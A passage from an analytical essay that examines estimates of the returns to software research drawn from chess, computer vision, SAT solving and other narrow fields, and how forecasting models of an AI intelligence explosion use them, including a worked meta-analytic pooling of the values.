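The choice of field also changes how long a given amount of progress takes. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress at recent rates equals 24 doublings of software. Their central case makes software progress eight times as fast when automation begins. Each later doubling then takes

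2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is 0.3 and measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up progress. If r stayed constant, the 24 doublings would take about six months with the vision result, 29 months with the chess result and under three months with the SAT result. All three would take longer with a falling r. Even the chess result implies faster progress than today's, because the initial eightfold speed-up comes from separate evidence, including surveys of AI researchers.

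### Which corrections suit other fields

The chess column needs adjusting because some of its factors make sense only for vision. The clearest case is the factor of 9/16, which comes from doubling times measured in vision and isn't needed for Stockfish's record. Removing it raises the chess result from 0.71 to 1.26, slightly above Davidson and Houlden's own 1.2.

The results nearly agree because the scale correction alone lowers the vision value to 0.81, almost the same as the chess value. So if each value gets only the scale correction it needs, starting the chain from chess or vision makes little difference to the result.

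The correction for fixed experiment compute also fits chess badly, in this case because it is too small. It lowers r by a quarter, which is meant for a value based on counting researchers, but the chess value is based on counting tests. The appropriate factor for chess is 1 − ε. Davidson and Houlden set ε at one half, so the uncorrected r should be halved rather than lowered by a quarter, which gives 0.84 instead of 1.26.

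There is also little reason to add a post-training adjustment to the chess value. The adjustment compensates for improvements missing from vision's training record, but Stockfish's record includes every kind of change to the engine. Without the adjustment, the chess value is 0.58.

The doubling for capability applies if a forecaster takes the chess value as the return on training efficiency at an AI company, because the company can train a better model. If the forecaster takes it as the return on efficiency in running models, the doubling does not apply and the result falls to 0.29. The chess value can give results from 0.29 to 1.26, depending on which corrections the forecaster applies.

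The SAT value of r fails at an earlier step, reaching 10.3 before the downward adjustments. OpenAI's staff has been growing by about 1.2 doublings a year, so this value would imply more than twelve doublings of software a year, or an improvement of several thousandfold. Davidson and Houlden assume four doublings a year, a sixteenfold improvement. Most of the mismatch probably comes from slow growth in the number of SAT authors, which none of the adjustments corrects for.

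The same comparison can supply a starting value without data from any narrow field. Dividing four software doublings a year by 1.2 staff doublings gives about 3.3, compared with the 4 that Davidson and Houlden derive from vision. Applying their three downward adjustments then gives 0.96, just below the threshold. This estimate also depends on their guesses about post-training and capability, which are already included in the three-month doubling time. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of eight or nine months, shorten it to six for post-training, and halve that for capability.

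One of their assumptions also conflicts with the chain. Their median parameters are β = 0.25, λ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. The first two imply a λ/β of 2.4, which is higher than every narrow-domain value except the one for SAT solving. If they had also used ε = 0.5 to correct for fixed experiment compute, and if compute in vision grew as fast as the number of authors, r would have fallen from 4 to 2 at that step and the chain would have ended at 0.8. They chose a smaller reduction partly because growing compute hasn't let companies run more experiments at frontier scale.

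In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden check the result by leaving out capability gains. They lower the vision value to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running efficiency, raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation, and conclude that r above 1 still seems fairly likely. But they don't apply the reductions for fixed experiment compute, fixed scale and approaching limits, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration with fixed hardware therefore depends on capability gains being worth much more than extra copies.

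### Models built on other evidence

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts by extrapolating METR's time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. In the model, takeoff after that point depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group contrasts this approach with Davidson and Houlden's reliance on efficiency trends. It says that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

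In the model, software progress follows the Jones equation, and research effort equals taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Better taste alone can make progress accelerate if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. The model therefore requires a value for β, but r gives only the ratio λ/β. Of the five narrow-domain records, only Stockfish's has enough data to estimate λ and β separately. If its β of 0.476 carried over to frontier research, taste would have to double about once for every two doublings of effective compute to accelerate progress on its own.

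METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to eight. Kwa sets β between 0.3 and 1, based on what he calls educated guesses from other timelines models and from asking around. He cites no chess, vision or SAT data for this range.

Kwa's other ranges still imply values of r. They correspond to a λ between 0.8 and 1 and an ε between 0.65 and 0.88. At the midpoints, λ/β is about 1.4, close to the vision value, and the labour-only r is about 0.33, close to the 0.32 calculated from OpenAI's inputs. Combining one of these ranges with a narrow-domain exponent would be a mistake. Using Stockfish's β with Kwa's λ, for example, gives a λ/β of about 1.9, more than twice the chess value, because Stockfish's own λ is as unusual as its low β.

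The returns also matter less in METR's model than in a takeoff model, because Kwa forecasts the period before full automation, when companies are still adding chips and staff. The median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032, and even a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. The model never reaches full automation, so it can't show whether progress would accelerate afterward.

In May 2026, Tom Davidson and others published a growth model with an innovation network, where progress in one sector can speed up research in another. Cunningham and colleagues explain when progress accelerates in this model. The modeller makes a table of how strongly each accumulating input, such as software, chips or data, raises the growth of every other input. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

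In such a model, a value from chess or vision could inform only the software loop, and a value below 1 would no longer rule out acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' version adds two economic loops, in which revenue from better AI pays for more compute and data. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.83, the chess value, and research responds as strongly to extra compute as to better AI. If a 1% gain in capability also raises revenue by 0.3%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.5%, the economic loops add 0.15 and 0.25, for a total of about 1.2. The economic loops are slower, though, because companies have to earn the money and build the data centres.

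Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model with growth rates from language models and AI companies. They cite the 2024 paper only for the finding that past software progress couldn't sustain an acceleration without AI doing some of the research. They estimate that an acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, although it has been rising.

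In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates two returns that most of the other models combine. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of automated labour doubles for each doubling of research. The capability return measures how fast AI takes over tasks that only people could do, and so raises the limit those tasks put on research. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations.

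The vision study has little influence on Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency return. Tadepalli relies mainly on the rate of fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, and combines it with three estimates of training efficiency from a literature that includes the vision study. The pooled growth rate is 0.92 a year, which happens to equal the vision rate. The estimated return is lower than vision's 1.44 because staff at AI companies grew faster (0.86 a year) than the number of vision authors (0.64).

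If the chess value replaced 1.07, there would be no explosion in the central case, however fast capability improved. With the SAT value instead, the capability return of 3.45 would become the limit, so an even higher narrow-domain value would not help.

### Agreement from shared sources

| Model | Starting evidence on returns | Main corrections | Value or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | all five narrow fields, mainly vision | up for post-training and capability, down for fixed hardware | 0.5 to 2 |
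| *GATE*, March 2025 | fields such as vision and chess | none for scale | about 1.25 |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | vision | two upward, three downward | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | time horizons and estimates of research taste | taste modelled separately | β compared with growth in taste |
| METR, February 2026 | other timelines models and informal advice | experiment compute included | β from 0.3 to 1 |
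| Innovation network, May 2026 | growth of AI-company staff, among other inputs | loops between sectors added | acceleration if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | language models and AI companies | AI's effect on research measured separately | return to research of about 1 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, October 2026 | mainly language models, with some vision | capability treated separately | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |

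The values near 1.2 are less of a consensus than they seem, because they share a source. The default in *GATE*, Davidson and Houlden's median, and Eth and Davidson's range all go back to the 2024 estimates. Tadepalli lists five published estimates beside his own, and all five also come from the 2024 work. One is the 2024 chess value, two are the Forethought estimates, and two are Ho and Whitfill's values for language models and vision, which use the 2024 method.

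Ho and Whitfill's value for vision is 1.26, compared with 1.44 in the original, so estimates vary even within the same field and method. Applying Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to 1.26 would give 1.08 and lower the chance of acceleration from 58% to 53%. Kwa's midpoint of 1.4 may have a similar origin, because he based his guesses partly on other models.

The calibrations by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues are more independent, since most of their evidence on efficiency comes from language models. But both use staff numbers to measure the growth of research, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a company's total headcount may not track its number of researchers. If research staff grew more slowly than total staff, both estimates of the return would be too low.

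## How much weight the values deserve

Epoch AI and Forethought disagree about which of the five values matters most. Epoch AI gives the chess value the most weight because chess has the best data. It considers that value weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research is anything like chess research. Across all five fields, however, it finds returns above 1 very plausible.

In their analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson favour the computer vision estimate because today's AI systems rely on deep learning, and SAT solvers and linear programming usually don't. They say the same of the programs behind the chess estimate, but that isn't quite right, because Stockfish has used a small neural network since 2020.

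Epoch AI's argument is about reliability, or how accurately a study measured r in its own field. Eth and Davidson's is about relevance, or how close r in that field is likely to be to r in frontier research. Both arguments can be correct, and statistics offers a way to combine them. If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add:

total variance = s² + t²

Each value's weight is inversely proportional to its total variance, which combines s, the standard error of the measured value, and t, the typical difference between r in that field and r at the frontier. Both s and t are on a natural-log scale, where an error of 0.69 is a factor of two.

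For chess s is about 0.18, and for vision it is about 0.33. If t were zero for both, chess would deserve 3.3 times the weight of vision. But if r in vision exactly equaled the frontier value, a typical difference of only 31% between r in chess and the frontier value would make the two equally useful. If the typical difference is a factor of 1.5 for vision and 2 for chess, vision deserves almost twice the weight. Eth and Davidson's ranking therefore requires only a modest gap in relevance.

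It also requires the standard error for vision to be about right, which is doubtful, because the 0.33 assumes both the Jones model and the nine-month doubling time. The vision value is also almost identical to the simple ratio of growth rates, and in chess that ratio was too high by a factor of 2.9. If an error of that size were typical for vision too, chess would deserve more weight unless its own t were about a factor of three. The error for vision is probably smaller, though, because its research input doubled nine times, which gave the ratio more time to settle.

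The standard error for chess also omits some sources of error. Erdil and colleagues calculated it by refitting their model to 100 resampled versions of the data, which accounts for noise but not for a mistake in converting Elo points to computing power. They found that the estimates of β, λ and r depend substantially on how randomness enters the model.

### Pooling the five values

Random-effects pooling, a method from meta-analysis, applies the same reasoning to all five fields. It treats the fields as a sample from a larger population of software fields, each with its own true r, and estimates how much r varies across that population. The calculation here is an illustration based on the 2024 values, not a published estimate.

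| Field | ln r | Standard error of ln r | Weight if all fields share one r | Weight if r varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | −0.19 | 0.18 | 64% | 35% |
| Computer vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 19% | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.63 | 5% | 13% |
| SAT solving | 1.26 | 0.51 | 8% | 17% |
| Linear programming | 0.07 | 0.77 | 4% | 10% |

Errors are measured on a log scale because r is a ratio, so overestimating it by a factor of two is as serious as underestimating it by a factor of two. For chess, the standard error is 0.15 divided by 0.825. For the other fields, it is the width of the 90% interval in logs divided by 3.29, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of its centre.

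Suppose first that all five fields have the same r and differ only through measurement error. Each value y then gets a weight w = 1/s², and the weighted mean m corresponds to an r of 1.08. The scatter around that mean is

Q = Σw(y − m)²

With five values, measurement error alone would make Q about 4 on average. It is actually 8.7, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The excess gives an estimate of the true variance between fields:

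τ² = (Q − 4) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 4.7/25.9 = 0.18

The between-field spread τ is therefore 0.43, a typical difference of about 1.5-fold. Each field's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²), and the mean rises to 1.36. Chess's share of the weight falls from 64% to 35%, because precise knowledge of one field is less useful when fields differ.

A takeoff model needs a forecast for one new field, which is more uncertain than the mean. The standard error of the mean is 0.27 and the spread between fields is 0.43, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.27² + 0.43²), or 0.51. The multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.35 instead of 1.645, because five values estimate the spread only roughly. This gives an interval from about 0.4 to 4.5, with a 71% chance that r in the new field is above 1.

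### The influence of SAT solving

SAT solving contributes 5.4 of the 8.7 in Q, but it has the weakest data of the fields. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time from Moore's law and one sentence in an abstract.

That sentence gives only a minimum, so the true rate could be higher. But the study behind it counted solved problems, and that count doesn't convert directly into a doubling time. Grace's competition data also imply a much lower r, roughly 0.6 to 1.7. The published interval for SAT solving assumes the two-year doubling time is exact, so it includes none of this uncertainty.

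The table shows how the pooled result changes with the treatment of this one field.

| Treatment of SAT solving | Mean r | Spread between fields (τ) | 90% interval for a new field | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published value and interval | 1.36 | 0.43 | 0.4 to 4.5 | 71% |
| Published value, with a further twofold error | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.6 to 2.2 | 63% |
| Value of 1.0, from the middle of Grace's range | 0.98 | 0 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 44% |
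| Left out | 0.97 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 44% |

Excluding SAT solving, the four remaining values differ no more than their measurement errors would predict, so the estimated spread in r across those fields is zero. But the errors are so large that the data are also consistent with r typically differing more than twofold between fields.

The last interval is therefore too narrow. It also mostly reflects chess, which now has 69% of the weight. If 73 Elo points, rather than 99, count as a doubling of computing power, the chess value rises to 1.12 and the pooled mean to 1.20.

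The results also depend on how the standard errors are estimated. The vision estimate has a narrow centre and long tails, so using the middle half of its distribution gives a standard error of only 0.19, about the same as for chess. If all the standard errors except the one for chess are estimated this way, the mean without SAT solving is 1.14, the spread is 0.23, and the chance that r is above 1 is 65%.

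These are all defensible ways to summarise the same paper, and they give means from 0.97 to 1.36. SAT solving deserves much less weight than its published interval would give it, and perhaps none. Without it, the other narrow fields put r close to 1 and don't show which side of the threshold a new field would be on.

### Adding doubt about transfer

The pooled interval applies to a new field drawn from the same population as the five fields studied, and frontier language-model research may not belong to that population. Researchers chose the five fields because research returns could be measured there. The forecast therefore needs an additional error term for applying these results to frontier language models. That term can't be estimated from the five values because none of them comes from a frontier company.

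The weight that values from narrow domains deserve depends on what else the forecaster knows. Suppose the forecaster also has a direct estimate of r from frontier research, with a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. The standard error of ln r is then ln 2/1.645, or 0.42. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports about this accuracy for its estimate of 1.07.

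If V is the variance of the narrow-domain forecast and d is the standard error of the direct estimate, the narrow values' share of the weight is

d² / (d² + V)

With all five fields and no extra doubt, V is 0.51², or 0.26, and the share is 41%. Including a transfer error with a standard deviation of ln 2 adds 0.48 to V and lowers the share to 19%. This assumes roughly a two-in-three chance that transfer changes r by less than a factor of two in either direction.

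| Standard deviation of the transfer error | Weight with all five fields | Weight without SAT solving |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 89% |
| ln 2 (a factor of two) | 19% | 26% |
| ln 3 (a factor of three) | 11% | 13% |

The 89% weight is far too high. It comes from the estimated spread of zero, and would mean that four records of chess, vision, games and linear programming are eight times as informative about language models as a study of language models. Once the calculation includes a realistic transfer error, dropping SAT solving barely changes the weight.

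A factor of two is a reasonable choice for that error. Different sets of corrections to the chess value gave results from 0.29 to 1.26, and the middle of that range on a log scale is about a factor of two from either end. These results aren't a random sample, and someone who thinks automated research will be very different from human research could justify a factor of three or more. A much smaller factor is hard to defend, because the choice of corrections alone can change the result that much.

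With a twofold transfer error, combining the direct estimate of 1.07 with all five narrow values gives 1.12, or 1.04 if SAT solving is left out. The weight given to the narrow values matters little here because the two kinds of evidence happen to agree. Including all five also tightens the 90% range only slightly, from a factor of 2 on either side of the direct estimate to about 1.9 on either side of the combined one.

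The calculation treats the errors in the two sources as independent, but they aren't entirely, because Tadepalli's estimate draws partly on the vision study and both sources rely on the Jones model. If that model is wrong, averaging won't cancel the error, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

### Correcting a bias instead of lowering the weight

Forecasters should give a value less weight when its error could go either way. When they know the error's direction and rough size, they should correct the value instead. Experiment compute is the clearest case for correction. If the compute elasticity is two thirds, r for a growing workforce on fixed chips is a third of λ/β.

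Suppose a forecaster has a direct labour-only estimate of 0.32, the value from OpenAI's growth rates, and combines it with an uncorrected narrow-domain value of 0.97. If the narrow value gets 41% of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.50. Cutting its weight to 19% brings the estimate down to 0.40, which is still too high. Dividing 0.97 by three first gives 0.32, and the combined estimate is then 0.32 at any weight. (The exact match is a coincidence.)

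Lowering the weight reduces the effect of the bias but also discards information from the narrow fields. The correction moves the centre of the forecast by ln 3 on the log scale. Only the uncertainty about the correction's size belongs in the variance. That uncertainty is fairly small here, because an elasticity between 0.59 and 0.75 means multiplying by between 0.41 and 0.25, a much narrower range than the twofold transfer error allows.

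It is better to average the values of λ/β first and multiply by 1 − ε once at the end. A direct labour-only estimate already depends on the same elasticity, so an error in the elasticity would push that estimate and the adjusted average in the same direction. The adjustment does not work if labour and compute are strong complements, because the condition for an explosion is then different.

Biases that affect only some fields need correcting before the values are pooled. The vision value, for example, includes gains from growing scale. A bias that all five fields share is harder to notice. If every value were double its true size, τ would not change, so close agreement among narrow fields is no evidence that their values transfer.

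Some differences between these domains and frontier language models, such as how well automated researchers can work in parallel or how broadly to count research input, could bias the values in either direction. Any correction would be a guess, so this uncertainty belongs in the transfer error.

### Arguments for ignoring the values and for keeping them

A commenter on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, published in January 2026, argues that records of human research provide no evidence about such a takeoff, because it would require some mental ability that AI systems can increase but people hardly can. This could be the ability to find good designs from far fewer experiments, or to quickly develop theory that would have taken people a thousand years. The commenter compares using human records to predicting how fast COVID-19 would spread by studying the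 years before it existed.

The list's author replies that AI systems early in a takeoff may look much like a large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If so, low returns today would make the first rounds of acceleration less likely. The commenter answers that if AI systems at one level of ability don't start an explosion, that shows only that the level was too low, and the next advance might still be enough.

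The author's reply seems right for the period just after automation, which is also the period that r describes best. The commenter may well be right about what comes later. But the commenter's argument applies equally to estimates from frontier companies, since their past progress also came from human researchers. It is therefore a reason to trust r less in general, not a reason to prefer OpenAI's growth rates to Stockfish's.

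There is also a more practical reason to give the values almost no weight. With a threefold transfer error, including them changes the direct estimate of 1.07 by less than 3%. A modeller could reasonably decide that so small a change doesn't justify defending five sets of corrections. But this argument depends on having a decent direct estimate, and the available ones disagree.

Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for language models as 1.07 to 3.21, centred on about 1.85. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, which uses staff numbers instead of paper counts, equals the interval's lower bound.

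When direct estimates conflict like this, narrow-domain values can serve as a prior, or starting guess. Someone estimating r for language models could start from the pooled values, widened to allow for error in transfer, instead of the deliberately vague prior that Erdil and colleagues used. With a twofold transfer error, this prior moves Ho and Whitfill's central estimate from 1.85 to 1.78. A change this small is about right, since a prior from other fields shouldn't override data on language models.

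But a forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Erdil and colleagues warn against basing a prior on beliefs that already come from the data. A forecaster who has seen a high estimate for language models might decide that vision is the most relevant field because its value is also high, and then use that value as a prior for the language-model estimate. The two numbers would seem to support each other, even though the forecaster chose one because of the other.

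Narrow fields can also test the form of the model, and chess is more useful for this than all the others together. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that their measure of research input had no effect on progress in the US productivity data (p = 0.13), but they could in chess. On the final fifth of the chess record, the model that included an effect from research gave the observed results about 16 times the probability that the model without one did. This is a modest advantage over roughly 50 observations, but no frontier company has published data that allow even this test.

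The test is better at rejecting models than confirming them. If a growth equation can't describe a field with eleven years of detailed records, there is little reason to trust it at a company with three annual averages. An equation that does describe chess may still fail for language models. The chess record has already given a reason to be cautious about dividing growth rates, which also applies to estimates from frontier companies, even if their r is different.

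### What could replace them

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from analyzing existing data statistically, and that experiments would now teach them more. They suggest using controlled training runs to measure how much software progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since done at small scale. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, and testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones.

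These experiments would mostly replace the corrections to the narrow-domain values, not the values themselves. Random budgets would show how much researchers depend on compute, and tests at several scales would show how much of a small-scale gain survives. Neither would directly measure β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, because that requires following a field as it uses up its easier ideas, and a short experiment uses up very few. Ho and Whitfill also warn that testing an algorithm at frontier scale requires the compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

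*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* grades possible evidence from both events and experiments by strength. Its author would count it as strong evidence for high returns if progress kept accelerating after chip supplies had nearly stopped growing. A good randomised trial, or any study that cleanly separated the effect of labour from that of compute, would also be strong evidence. If a company with less compute kept up with its rivals through talent, as the author thinks Anthropic has done in recent years, that would be medium-strength evidence. Large productivity gains from automated coding would be weaker evidence, because once AI does all the research, choosing what to work on will probably limit progress more than coding does.

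The test involving chip supplies is particularly good because it doesn't require anyone to estimate ε, though nobody can apply it yet. AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but the leading companies were also buying far more computing power, so faster progress alone is not enough to show that labour has high returns.

According to the list, it would be strong evidence against a compute bottleneck if optimisers from small projects worked well in large ones, or if groups with little compute kept making important discoveries. Muon is one such optimiser, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many others failed along the way. The author expects only weak evidence about how quickly ideas will run out, because current progress is a poor guide to how hard it will be to find ideas that nobody has looked for yet.

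AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work done autonomously had reached 26% by August 2026. This figure measures automation rather than r, the returns to additional research. It can help estimate r only if the increase in labour is large enough to have a visible effect.

If AI does 26% of the work, the effect is probably too small to detect. Assuming people kept doing as much work as before, total work rose by 35%. With λ = 1, this would turn a threefold annual gain in software efficiency into a 4.4-fold gain, and published estimates of the annual gain already differ by more than that. If AI did 90% of the work, the total would be ten times the human part, and the effect should be much easier to detect. Even then, a company would have to show that the AI was doing useful research that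 nobody would otherwise have done, and that the chips running it had not been taken from experiments.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for AI systems that do research. They also suggest reporting the pace of algorithmic progress and the share of research contributions that AI systems produce. They say current voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. They also say existing legal requirements either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies should report about it.

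The pace of efficiency gains in frontier models may be the most valuable of these measurements. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so a company that published a consistent series for its own models would contribute more than another study of chess or SAT solving.

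The narrow-domain values would matter little once the direct estimate became moderately precise. With all five fields and a twofold transfer error, the values' weight falls to 5% when the direct estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 1.4 of the truth.
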